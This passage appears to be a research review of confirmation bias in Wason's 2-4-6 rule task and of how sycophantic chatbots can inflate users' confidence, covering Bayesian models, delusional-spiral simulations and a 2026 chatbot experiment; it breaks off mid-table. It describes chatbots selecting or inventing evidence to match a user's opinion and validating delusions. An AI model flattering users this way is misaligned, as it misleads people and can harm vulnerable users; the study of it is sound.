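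Telling people to try to refute their hypotheses may even do harm in a complicated problem. Garavan and colleagues built a larger universe of 55 objects. Ten science students learned to generate several hypotheses and try to refute them, practised on number puzzles, and then explored the universe for two hours. Ten others had comparable instructions that mentioned neither idea. The researchers counted how many of the universe's eight laws each student discovered. These counts added up to 8 for the trained students and 27 for the others. With so few students, the size of the gap is uncertain, and the training combined two pieces of advice, either of which could have caused the lower total.

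One student in the trained group suspected, correctly, that something surrounded a white rectangle. He tried to refute the idea by firing from inside the invisible boundary, where it has no effect. He dropped the idea after two more shots, one of them through a grey object that had no boundary. His hypothesis was vague, and he did not yet know enough to test it properly. Tweney later proposed that people should look for confirmation early in an inquiry and for disconfirmation later, once they know more. Garavan and colleagues tried to test this by showing half the students a map of 25 earlier experiments. The map made no measurable difference, apparently because most students paid it little attention.

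People also need to follow up on results that contradict their hypothesis. In a 1993 experiment by Dunbar, 20 people tried to work out how certain genes control others, after a learning phase suggested that genes switch each other on. The true mechanism was inhibition, but 13 of the 20 still believed in activation at the end. Those who found the mechanism had set themselves a new goal of explaining the results that didn't fit. Those who failed stretched the activation hypothesis to cover them. People first got these results from tests they had designed to confirm activation, so negative testing did not explain the difference between the two groups.

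### Turning "no" into a second rule

In another of their 1980 experiments, Tweney and colleagues asked participants to discover two rules, called DAX and MED, instead of one. Increasing triples such as 2-4-6 were DAX, and all other triples were MED. The experimenter answered "DAX" or "MED" where Wason had answered yes or no, so each answer gave the same information as before. Yet 60% of participants named the DAX rule correctly at their first announcement. Gorman, Stafford and Gorman used the harder rule "three different numbers" and found that 88% of participants solved the two-rule version, compared with 21% for the ordinary version.

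Participants in the 1980 experiment tested outside their own hypothesis with fewer negative tests than the people whom Tweney and colleagues had told to disconfirm. Suppose a participant thinks that DAX means "add two each time". They eventually wonder about MED, and may guess that it means "unequal steps". They test this guess with a triple that fits it, say 2-4-7, and learn that the triple is DAX, which refutes both guesses. The participant has run a positive test, as people usually do, but of a hypothesis about MED. They did not have to aim at refuting a favourite guess, something Poletiek thought people could not do.

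Having a second rule to find seems to help people more than what that rule is called. *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task* (Ball and Gale, 2006) compared the labels DAX and MED with "fits" and "does not fit", while still asking for two rules, and people did better than usual with either pair. This counts against the explanation that people neglect a "no" because it sounds negative and that a name like MED fixes this. The benefit also remains when experimenters hold the number of triples constant, so trying more triples does not fully explain it.

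Gale and Ball (2005), in *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, doubted that triples such as 2-4-7 were responsible. They had noticed that people who solved the task had usually tried a descending triple, so they gave 43 psychology students 2-4-6 as an example of DAX and either 6-4-2 (23 students) or 4-4-4 (20 students) as an example of MED. Each student proposed ten triples and made a single guess at the rules. Seventeen students (74%) in the 6-4-2 group found the DAX rule, compared with four (20%) in the 4-4-4 group.

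Gale and Ball explain this by the contrast each example suggests. The triples 2-4-6 and 6-4-2 contain the same numbers in opposite orders, which draws attention to order. Comparing 2-4-6 with 4-4-4 instead draws attention to its numbers being different, and some students announced "three different numbers" as the DAX rule. The 20% success rate is about what people achieve in the ordinary task, so one accurate but unhelpful example may have cancelled the benefit of looking for two rules. However, the experiment had no group without a MED example for comparison.

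None of the ten students who never proposed a descending triple found the rule, compared with 21 of the 33 who did. Increasing triples with unequal steps, such as 2-4-7, mattered less. Successful students tried an average of 0.71 of them and unsuccessful students 0.64. At that average, at least six of the 21 successful students tried none. Only a triple of that kind could have refuted "numbers rising by equal steps", so these students must have found the true rule without refuting this narrower one, probably because they thought of order alone and preferred it.

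### Opposites and several hypotheses

If contrasts help people think of the right rule, one could teach people to make their own. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports an experiment with 180 people divided equally into three groups. One group learned to write down a property of 2-4-6, then its opposite, and to build the next triple from the opposite. Someone who wrote "increasing" and "decreasing" might try 6-4-2. Another group listed properties and built triples from those. The third had no training. Everyone could announce up to three rules.

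The opposites group had a success rate of 78%, compared with 38% for those who only listed properties and 37% for those without training, so looking closely at the starting triple was not enough. The opposites group was already ahead at the first announcement and tested fewer triples per announcement than the untrained group, though successful participants took longer. The opposites group also tried more descending triples and used fewer triples to repeat the same idea. They were no more likely to vary the steps between the numbers, as Gale and Ball also found.

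The method suited this rule particularly well because the rule concerned only order, which is easy to notice and has an obvious opposite. It would help less with a rule based on a property that people don't think to write down.

Positive tests can supply the contrast if the starting example doesn't fit the rule. Branchini and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Rossi and colleagues in which the true rule was "decreasing numbers" and 2-4-6 was given as a triple that did not fit. Many participants guessed "ascending odd numbers", tried triples like 3-5-7, and were told no. Compared with people on the usual task, they proposed almost twice as many triples before their first announcement and received more than four times as many "no" answers. More than half named the true rule on their first attempt. No triple could fit both their early hypotheses and the true rule, so every positive test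 would refute those hypotheses.

Asking people to keep several hypotheses in mind has worked less consistently. *Scientific Induction* (Freedman, 1992) lists studies where it helped, studies where it did not, and one where it helped only when the true rule was narrower than the first guess. In Freedman's own experiment, the true rule was "three different numbers". The 120 students worked alone or in groups of about four, and wrote down either one or two hypotheses before each triple.

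Participants who wrote down two hypotheses got more results that contradicted a hypothesis than those who wrote down one, 8.25 on average compared with 5.50. They also stopped sooner, after about 10 triples instead of 16. But they were no more likely to find the rule, and they got fewer "no" answers, 1.00 on average compared with 2.88. Under this rule, only triples that repeat a number get a no. Across the whole experiment, participants who found the rule had received an average of 3.91 noes, and those who did not had received 0.12. Refuting narrow guesses did not tell people which triples the rule excluded. Groups got more noes than individuals did and found the rule more often.

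People may also struggle to think of a useful alternative. Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, contrast two lines of research. In one, people had to decide whether an invisible creature was a Glom or a Fizo, and saw how common each feature was in both species. They mostly asked about the features that best distinguished the two. In the other, 65 advanced medical students had to choose between two invented diseases. They knew how common a rash was in the first disease and could look up one more figure. Only 11 chose, on both of two problems, to find out how common the same symptom was in the second disease, the one figure that would have made the first informative. People seem to use an alternative well when someone gives it to them, but often fail to look for it otherwise. This may be why a second rule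 called MED helps more than advice to think of other hypotheses.

### Testing someone else's guess

Poletiek's difficulty should disappear when people test somebody else's hypothesis, since they don't have to regard it as their own best guess. Cowley and Byrne invented a participant called Peter, whose hypothesis was "even numbers ascending in twos", and asked people to test it for him. For each triple, people noted whether it fitted Peter's hypothesis and whether they expected it to fit the experimenter's rule. Cowley and Byrne counted a triple as an attempt to refute Peter's hypothesis if it didn't fit the hypothesis but the person expected it to fit the rule.

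In an experiment with 64 people, 90% of the tests were attempts to falsify the hypothesis when participants knew that the true rule was "any ascending numbers", compared with 22% when they did not know the true rule. The 90% figure shows that people understand how a counterexample works and can produce one, but not that they would look for one while still in doubt.

Another 32 people tested the same hypothesis without knowing the true rule. The experimenters told half of them that it was Peter's and the other half that it was their own. Attempts to refute made up 32% of tests when the hypothesis was Peter's and 7% when it was their own, but this difference was not statistically reliable. The difference in verdicts was reliable, with 10 of 16 people rejecting Peter's hypothesis and only 4 of 16 rejecting their own. The experimenters supplied the hypothesis in both cases, so nobody was defending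 an idea they had thought of themselves. Participants only had to judge the hypothesis, not find the true rule, so the experiment does not measure how often people discover the rule.

Knowing that a guess is wrong may matter more than whose guess it is. In 1993 Kareev and Halberstadt asked people to rate the usefulness of triples that imaginary participants had proposed. Raters found positive tests the most useful. When they knew the true rule, however, they rated refutations above confirmations, and rated negative tests that got a yes highest.

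Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, compared students who only evaluated a hypothesis with students who also had to generate it. The students who only evaluated consistently tried to disconfirm. Farris and Revlin argue that those who also generated the hypothesis used a "counterfactual" strategy. For example, a student who suspects the rule is "even numbers" assumes that this is false, proposes "odd numbers" instead, and tests 3-5-7. If 3-5-7 fits the rule, "even numbers" is wrong. An experimenter who compares 3-5-7 only with the latest hypothesis, "odd numbers", would record a positive test and might conclude that the student wanted to confirm that hypothesis.

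On this account, some of the apparent confirmation bias in the 2-4-6 task comes from how researchers score it. The account requires researchers to infer a student's intention from the order of their hypotheses, but a student may move from "even" to "odd" without meaning to refute anything. In a further experiment, Farris and Revlin found that people's choice of strategy also depended on how desirable the possible outcomes were. *Utilities in the 2-4-6 Task* likewise concludes that people are willing to produce negative sequences when these help them reach a goal.

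A real partner can take over the job of refuting a hypothesis. *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* (1989), a University of Maine dissertation, describes two experiments in which people tried to discover the rules behind sequences of playing cards. Some worked with a "kibitzer", a partner whose job was to disprove their hypotheses. The kibitzer more than doubled the rate of rule discovery in both experiments. An instruction to disconfirm reduced confirmatory plays in both, but without a kibitzer it raised discovery significantly only in the second. Everyone in that experiment had a partner, so simply having one cannot explain the kibitzer's effect. Later analysis suggested that kibitzers played more informative cards and perhaps made people less confident in their hypotheses.

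### Choosing tests or receiving the results

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, examined how well people learn from evidence that somebody else has chosen, like the kibitzer's cards. They showed 306 adults a machine and four objects, some of which were "nexioms" that could switch the machine on. Depending on the rule, the machine needed either any one nexiom or all of them together. With 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, there were 32 possibilities.

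A third of the participants tested whatever combinations they liked and stopped when they were ready. Each person in another third watched the tests and results of one of these explorers. Those in the last third proposed their own tests but received the results of an explorer's tests. The groups differed most under the rule people find harder, which required all the nexioms.

| Group (rule requiring all nexioms) | Identified the exact objects | Chose the right rule |
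|---|---|---|
| Chose tests and saw their results | 69% | 82% |
| Watched another person's tests and results | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but received another person's outcomes | 12% | 57% |

Explorers and watchers had the same evidence, so its quality cannot explain the gap between them. The gap probably arose because explorers picked tests to settle the question they had at that moment, while watchers may have had a different question in mind. People who only proposed tests did little better than guessing, which would give about 6% for the objects and 50% for the rule. Designing good tests evidently didn't help them without the results. They may also have done worse than the watchers because they mistook the outcomes for results of their own proposed tests, and so learned from wrong data.

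People can also overlook evidence they are given. In Garavan and colleagues' experiment, a map hung beside ten of the students throughout, and a glance at it could have refuted some of their hypotheses. Two or perhaps three of them ignored it completely, and others stopped looking at it once they were absorbed in their own experiments.

Self-chosen tests are not always better, however. In the 2-4-6 task, a randomly chosen example can refute a narrow hypothesis that people's own tests do not refute. The watchers in the nexiom experiment received tests that suited someone else's questions. How much a person gains from supplied examples depends on how the supplier picks them.

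### Which changes raise discovery

The experiments used different rules and scored success differently, so we can't rank the methods by comparing their percentages. Still, the experiments show that negative tests and discoveries often did not increase together.

| Change | Effect on testing | Effect on discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to disconfirm (Tweney and colleagues; Gorman, Stafford and Gorman) | More negative tests | No reliable gain |
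| The same, with no verdict on guesses until the end (Gorman and Gorman) | More refutations | Higher |
| Two hypotheses at a time (Freedman) | More refutations, fewer tests | No reliable gain |
| Two rules to find, DAX and MED (Tweney and colleagues) | Fewer negative tests than with an instruction to disconfirm | 60% at the first announcement, compared with the usual 20% or so |
| Building triples from opposites (Branchini and colleagues) | Fewer triples, more of them descending | 78%, compared with 37% |
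| Another person's hypothesis (Cowley and Byrne) | More attempts to refute, but not reliably | Not measured; more people rejected the wrong hypothesis |
| A partner who tries to disprove (*Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task*) | Fewer confirmatory plays | More than doubled |

An instruction to disconfirm a hypothesis doesn't specify what to test instead. The second rule, the list of opposites and the kibitzer's cards each gave people something specific to try or think about. Gorman and Gorman's result is the main exception, since their participants improved with the instruction alone, in a task where no experimenter corrected them along the way.

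## Why hypothesis-consistent examples can raise confidence without adding knowledge

Suppose an assistant knows that the rule behind 2-4-6 is "any three even numbers". A user guesses "consecutive even numbers in rising order", and the assistant offers 8-10-12 as another triple that fits. How much this should raise her confidence depends on how the assistant chose the triple. A random pick from all the triples that fit the rule would be very unlikely to produce consecutive even numbers unless her guess was right. But if the assistant chose a triple to match her guess, she would have got one like this whether she was right or wrong.

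Batista and Griffiths use this difference to argue that examples fitting a user's hypothesis can mislead her even if she has no confirmation bias. Their imagined user updates her beliefs by Bayesian inference, and her only mistake is assuming that the assistant ignores what she has told it when it picks examples.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The user sees some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each possible rule h a probability, p(h | d₀). Here d₀ is the triple 2-4-6.
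2. She tells the assistant a guess, g, which she draws from her current beliefs. If she gives a rule a 70% chance of being right, there is a 70% chance that she states it.
3. The assistant replies with an example, d₁, drawn from the cases that fit g. An unbiased assistant would ignore g and draw from the cases that fit the true rule.
4. The user takes d₁ for an independent draw from the true rule. She multiplies her belief in each rule by p(d₁ | h), the probability of that example under the rule, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

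Batista and Griffiths conclude that belief in each rule, averaged over many users, does not change, but that a user who sticks with her first guess becomes increasingly certain of it.

### A worked example with even numbers

Suppose triples can use only the ten even numbers from 2 to 20. If order matters and repeats are allowed, 1,000 triples fit the broad rule "any three evens", but only eight fit the narrow rule "consecutive rising evens", from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. Suppose also that the broad rule is true, and that before seeing any triple, the user thinks it is 50 times as likely as the narrow one.

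A random draw would produce 2-4-6 one time in eight under the narrow rule and one time in 1,000 under the broad rule. The triple is therefore 125 times as probable under the narrow rule, so the user multiplies her odds in favor of that rule by 125. She does the same when the assistant gives her 8-10-12.

| What the user has seen | Odds, narrow rule to broad rule | Belief in the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
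| Nothing yet | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| 2-4-6 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 2-4-6, then 8-10-12 | 312.5 to 1 | 99.7% |

After two triples she is almost certain of a false rule. A single unbiased example, drawn at random from the 1,000 triples that satisfy the broad rule, would have had a 99.2% chance of refuting her guess, because 992 of them break the narrow rule.

The jump from 2% to 71% depends on treating 2-4-6 as a random draw. In practice, whoever sets the puzzle chooses that triple because it suggests narrow rules, so the user has already mistaken a chosen example for a random one once before the assistant says anything.

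### Why the average belief does not move

Before the assistant replies, the user expects to see each possible example with a certain probability. Call it S(d₁):

S(d₁) = Σ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀), summed over all the rules h

By Bayes' rule, her belief in a rule h after seeing d₁ is

p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / S(d₁)

How often does the assistant actually give d₁? Across many users with the same beliefs, a share p(g | d₀) state the guess g, and the assistant answers that guess with d₁ with probability p(d₁ | g). Adding these up over all the guesses gives the same sum, S(d₁). To find the average new belief, multiply the belief after each example by how often that example occurs. S(d₁) cancels:

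average new belief = Σ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀), summed over all the examples d₁

The probabilities of all the examples under one rule add up to 1, which leaves p(h | d₀), the users' initial belief. The users as a group receive examples about as often as they expected to, so the group learns nothing.

In a hypothetical group of 7,000 users who have seen 2-4-6 and favor the narrow rule at 2.5 to 1, 5,000 state that rule. Each gets a fitting example and becomes 99.7% sure of the rule. The other 2,000 state the broad rule and get a random triple of evens. By chance, 16 of them get a consecutive triple and also become 99.7% sure of the narrow rule, while 1,984 see it refuted. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 71% (5,016 × 99.7% ÷ 7,000), but hardly anyone remains in doubt. If all 7,000 had received unbiased examples, about 6,944 would have seen the narrow rule refuted.

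The result that average belief does not change depends on users stating each rule with a probability equal to their belief in it. People may instead state whichever rule they find most probable, as Austerweil and Griffiths assumed in their defence of positive testing. Then all 7,000 users would state the narrow rule, and the average belief in it would rise from 71% to 99.7%. In this example, the assistant would move the group away from the truth, which is worse than the unchanged average that Batista and Griffiths derive.

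### Why each user grows surer

A person who repeats her guess keeps getting examples that fit it. Each example multiplies the odds by 125, so one more after 8-10-12 raises them from 312.5:1 to about 39,000:1.

Batista and Griffiths compare the long-run effects of unbiased examples and examples drawn from a user's guess. The user's belief in a rule depends on her starting belief and on the product of the probabilities that the rule gives to the examples. With unbiased examples, this product eventually becomes largest for the rule that best matches how the true cases arise, so her belief in the true rule approaches 100%, provided she was considering that rule. If the examples are instead drawn from her guess, the same calculation leads her to believe the guess.

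She could state a different rule in a later round, but at odds of 312.5 to 1, the chance that she states the broad rule next is only about 1 in 300, and it shrinks with every fitting example. In the long run, about 5,000 of the 7,000 users would become certain of the narrow rule and 2,000 of the broad one. Which group a user joins depends largely on the rule she guessed first.

The proviso about considering the true rule matters because real people may not have considered it. An ideal user has already thought of "any three evens", so she learns from 18-4-10 both that her guess is wrong and what to believe instead. Someone who has thought only of consecutive numbers would learn that she was wrong but still have to come up with a better rule.

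### If the user knows how the assistant chose

The user's confidence rises only because she believes the assistant draws its examples from the true rule. Suppose she knows instead that it picked 8-10-12 at random from the eight triples that fit her guess. All eight satisfy both rules, so she had a one-in-eight chance of seeing this triple whichever rule is true. The example multiplies her odds by 1, leaving them at 2.5 to 1, and more examples chosen the same way wouldn't change them.

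Even a slight suspicion makes a large difference. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant always matches its examples to her guess and a 90% chance that it draws them fairly, the probability of 8-10-12 under the broad rule is 0.1 × 1/8 plus 0.9 × 1/1,000, or 0.0134, compared with 0.125 under the narrow rule. Her odds rise to about 23 to 1 instead of 312.5 to 1. More fitting examples can never take them past 25 to 1, because a longer run also makes matching a more plausible explanation. At those odds, she would still be 96% sure of a false rule.

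Knowing how the assistant chose also doesn't tell her which rule is correct. She still leans towards the narrow rule at 2.5 to 1, and nothing the assistant gives her will change those odds, so she needs an example chosen in a different way.

### What people assume about examples

*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) sets out what a learner should conclude from the same example under different assumptions about where it came from.

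In weak sampling, someone picks a case without regard to the rule and then learns or announces whether it qualifies, as when participants in Wason's task propose their own triples. If the user herself proposes 8-10-12, both rules guarantee a yes, so the answer leaves her odds at 2.5 to 1. In strong sampling, the case is drawn at random from those that satisfy the true rule, and the same triple multiplies her odds by 125. An assistant's fitting examples can therefore mislead an ideal reasoner in a way that her own positive tests would not. Wason's students also became overconfident after their own tests, although those tests did not justify the added confidence.

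A user may go further and treat the assistant as a teacher, someone who knows the rule and picks examples to help her find it. In the model by Shafto and colleagues, the teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right rule:

P(teacher picks d when the rule is h) ∝ P(learner believes h after seeing d)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the more helpful examples, and Shafto and colleagues fixed it at 1. The learner knows that the teacher reasons this way and takes it into account when drawing conclusions, which the teacher can anticipate in turn. The model repeats this reasoning until the teacher's choices and the learner's conclusions stop changing.

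A teacher of the broad rule would choose 8-10-12 only about three times in a million, because nearly any other triple of evens would do more to correct the user. A teacher of the narrow rule would choose it one time in eight. If the assistant were such a teacher, this one example should therefore raise the user's odds on the narrow rule from 2.5:1 to about 97,000:1. The more helpful she thinks the assistant is, the more an example that merely agrees with her will mislead her.

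People do seem to reason this way. In a game that Shafto and colleagues gave to 73 students, players inferred the position of a hidden rectangle from points inside or outside it. Students who acted as teachers mostly marked the corners. Students who believed a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle tended to draw a rectangle with those points at its corners, while students who had picked their own points did not.

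In another experiment, 84 people saw three lines of different lengths as examples of a category and judged which other lengths belonged to it. Some were told that a teacher had selected the lines, and others that the lines were a random sample. The researchers varied what people were told independently of how the lines were actually chosen. People drew the category more narrowly when they believed a teacher had selected the lines.

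Learners can also treat what a teacher leaves out as evidence. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschool children a toy that squeaked, lit up, played music and contained a hidden mirror. For some children, an adult who seemed to know the toy demonstrated the squeaker and said, "This is how my toy works!" These children found an average of 0.72 of the other three functions. The average was 1.2 when the adult seemed to discover the squeaker by accident, and 1.3 when she gave the full demonstration but broke off to attend to something else. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that a knowledgeable teacher who was free to continue would have shown any other functions the toy had. A user might make a similar inference when an assistant never mentions a triple like 18-4-10.

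Good examples can also fail when learners misjudge where they came from. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* concerns teachers who really are helpful. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), learners who received helpful examples in the rectangle game but were told the examples were random did worse than learners who knew the truth. None of these experiments involved a chatbot or a learner who stated a guess that the teacher could flatter. They make it plausible that chatbot users assume their source is fair or helpful, but don't establish it. Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on people with their chatbot version of the 2-4-6 task.

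### A model of long conversations

A single counterexample refutes a guess about number triples, but evidence about medicine or politics is rarely so decisive, and a user may talk to an assistant for weeks. Chandra and colleagues simulated such conversations to explain what they call delusional spiralling, in which people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with a chatbot. One of their cases is Eugene Torres, an accountant who began by using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

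Their simulated user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation, they are safe. In each round, she voices one of the two opinions, drawn from her current beliefs. The bot privately receives two facts about the question, such as a study result or a report of a side effect. It tells her one of them, and she updates her beliefs.

In an impartial reply, the bot reports one of the two facts at random. In a sycophantic reply, it makes whichever claim would most increase her belief in the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to invent the claim. If she changes her mind, the bot supports her new opinion, because it does not favor any fixed one.

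| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| User's initial belief | 50% safe, 50% dangerous |
| Chance that a given fact points to the truth | 3 in 5 |
| Facts the bot receives per round | 2 |
| Rounds in a conversation | 100 |
| Sycophancy rate (share of replies that are sycophantic) | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 |
| Simulated conversations at each rate | 10,000 |
| Catastrophic spiral | The user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point |

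Chandra and colleagues chose these values because they seemed plausible, and found that the overall pattern did not depend strongly on them. They took a rough sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% for leading models from earlier studies. Those studies measured how often models changed their answers to suit users, so the rate is a loose guide to how often a chatbot selects its facts.

A naive user believes that every reply is impartial. An informed user knows that the bot may be sycophantic, initially treats every rate of sycophancy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and infers that rate and the truth about vaccines together. The table compares each case with the baseline, which is the rate of catastrophic spirals when the bot is always impartial.

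| User | Bot that may invent facts | Bot that reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Above baseline from a sycophancy rate of 0.1, reaching 50% of conversations at a rate of 1 | Fewer spirals, but still above baseline from a rate of 0.1 |
| Informed | Far fewer spirals; above baseline at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining | Above baseline from a rate of 0.2 |

Invented facts do more harm when they follow the user's opinion. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up random claims as often as the sycophantic bot flattered. The random bot caused some spirals, but at every rate above zero, naive users had significantly more with the sycophantic bot. Random claims don't follow the user's opinion, so they don't keep reinforcing an early error.

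### Why truthfulness and awareness help only in part

Each fact favours one side by three to two, so it changes a naive user's odds by a factor of 1.5. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, she needs to see twelve more misleading facts than helpful ones. With an impartial bot, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

A truthful sycophantic bot can support the user's opinion only when at least one of its two facts does. Each fact has a 2-in-5 chance of pointing towards danger, so at least one does with probability 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. If the user voices the false opinion that there is danger, the truthful sycophant will therefore back her up 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial bot and 100% for one that invents facts. This is why truthfulness reduces the number of spirals. But 64% is more than half, so as long as she keeps voicing that opinion, the true facts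 she hears will on average strengthen it.

Which opinion the user voices depends on what she already believes. Suppose the truthful bot is sycophantic in every round. While her belief in the falsehood is below about 71%, she voices the true opinion often enough that the replies move her back toward the truth on average. Above that level, they move her further toward the falsehood. If she starts at 50%, three more misleading facts than helpful ones are enough to take her past the threshold. With no limit on the length of the conversation, these parameters imply that about 15% of naive users would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood without hearing a false statement.

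Awareness also helps because an informed user notices when replies follow her opinions too closely and gives them less weight. If the bot is very sycophantic, she finds this out quickly and stays near 50%. She avoids the delusion but doesn't learn whether vaccines are safe, like the user who knows that 8-10-12 was chosen to please her and stays at 2.5 to 1.

Moderate sycophancy is harder to handle because some replies are informative and the user can't tell which. Selecting true facts to flatter her is also harder to detect than inventing them. A bot that invents facts supports her in every sycophantic round. A truthful one supports her 64% or 84% of the time, depending on which opinion she voices, compared with 40% or 60% for an impartial bot. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this smaller difference from an impartial bot explains why, among informed users, the truthful sycophant caused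 more spirals than the bots that invented facts.

They compare the informed user's position to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics about a prosecutor and a judge. In an example with 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor arranges a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. Half of those flagged are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how the test works and reasons correctly. Still, by choosing which evidence the judge sees, the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as a perfect test would have produced.

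This effect has a limit, which qualifies the title's claim about "ideal Bayesians". If an informed user's picture of the bot is correct, then when she reaches 99% confidence she must be right at least 99 times for every time she is wrong. Starting from 50%, she can therefore become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she thought possible. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that the chart for informed users has a scale that stops at 1.5%, while the one for naive users runs to 60%. The large effects in the simulation occur among users who do the arithmetic perfectly but are wrong about the bot. Chandra and colleagues reply that small percentages matter when a product has a billion users.

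### What the idealised user leaves out

Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal user as an upper bound, so if perfect reasoners are vulnerable, ordinary people should be too. This holds only for people in the simulated user's situation. She can only state an opinion and read the reply, and never proposes a test, asks for the case against her view or looks anything up. Batista and Griffiths give their user no more freedom, so neither model can show whether an agreeable assistant changes the tests people choose for themselves. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) raises another objection to the one-to-one set-up: people also form their beliefs by talking to others who disagree with them.

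Letting users check answers does not necessarily solve the problem, because sycophancy can arise even when nobody rewards agreement directly. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable on the user's topic as the company advertises. A well-informed source gives answers that differ sharply from what the user already thinks, so a less reliable assistant can look better informed by exaggerating. Exaggeration still helps if the user checks every answer equally often. But if she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best with an assistant that moves some answers towards her existing view, where she is less likely to check them.

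Checking the assistant's facts would not help someone testing a rule in any case, since 8-10-12 really does satisfy it.

Real assistants are usually less one-sided than the one in Batista and Griffiths's derivation. Suppose each example has a 90% chance of being chosen to match the user's guess and a 10% chance of being drawn fairly. Over ten examples, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will refute "consecutive rising evens". When one counterexample is enough to refute a guess, an assistant that is very sycophantic on average can still correct the user.

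A result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) fits this more hopeful picture. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it, yet the conversations brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not leave people significantly further apart than having no chat.

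Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some sycophancy and allow for it, and that only sycophancy beyond what they are used to distorts their choices. If so, step 4 of Batista and Griffiths's argument is too pessimistic about many users. But Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, which is that the chatbot still raised opposing arguments. People's choices moved closer together when it raised a greater share of them. An assistant that supplies only triples that fit the user's hypothesis gives the user no comparable information.

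Other evidence suggests that people can know about sycophancy and still not allow for it. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but Chandra and colleagues note that both kept spiralling. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of awareness directly in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".

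The warning made people trust the chatbot slightly less and rate it as less objective. It did not reliably change how much they thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The warning may still have a modest benefit, because the uncertainty range for its effect on feeling in the right includes reductions slightly larger than the smallest one Ibrahim and colleagues set out to detect. The simulated informed user does far better, but she knows exactly how a sycophantic bot selects its replies and can calculate how much to discount each one. A warning banner doesn't give real users the information they would need to do that.

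Much of what chatbots say in real delusional spirals also contains no evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots summarised the user's own thoughts back to them in 36.3% of messages and ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5%. Often they did both, restating an idea and then calling it a breakthrough. An ideal Bayesian who knew that a summary only repeated her own words would become no surer after reading it. If such messages help to convince real people, then selected evidence explains only part of their growing confidence.

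## The 2026 rule-discovery experiment with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of the 2-4-6 task in which a chatbot supplies the triples, and reported the results in a February 2026 paper. They recruited 557 people aged 18 to 82, with an average age of 43, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant received $1.10, and the median participant took 5.4 minutes.

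The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Someone who sees 2-4-6 and guesses "even numbers going up by two" is therefore partly right and only needs to drop the second condition.

The task had three rounds. In the first, participants saw 2-4-6, typed a guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. In each of the next two rounds, the chatbot showed them one new triple, and they guessed and rated again. Participants never proposed triples of their own.

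The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat. Batista and Griffiths wrote five sets of background instructions for it, and each participant used a version with one of these sets.

| Assistant | Instructions | Possible triple after the guess "increases by 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | Show triples that fit the participant's guess and the true rule | 8-10-12 |
| Disconfirming | Show triples that break the guess but satisfy the true rule | 2-8-14 |
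| Random | Show triples from a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the guess | 18-4-10 |
| Agreeable | Validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically; nothing about which triples to show | Left to the model |
| Default | Run the task; nothing about which triples to show | Left to the model |

The triples 8-10-12 and 2-8-14 come from the paper, while 18-4-10 illustrates what a random list might contain. The first three assistants had instructions to show only triples that satisfy the true rule, so all their examples should have been known positives.

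### How many people found the rule

Of the 557 participants, 504 gave a final guess. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a language model, graded these guesses. It counted a guess as correct only if the sole requirement was that the numbers be even. "Even numbers increasing by 2" was too narrow, and "any three numbers" was too broad.

| Assistant | Found the rule | Discovery rate | Mean change in confidence, in points |
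|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28 of 95 | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14 of 99 | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | 12 of 102 | 11.8% | Plotted in a chart only |
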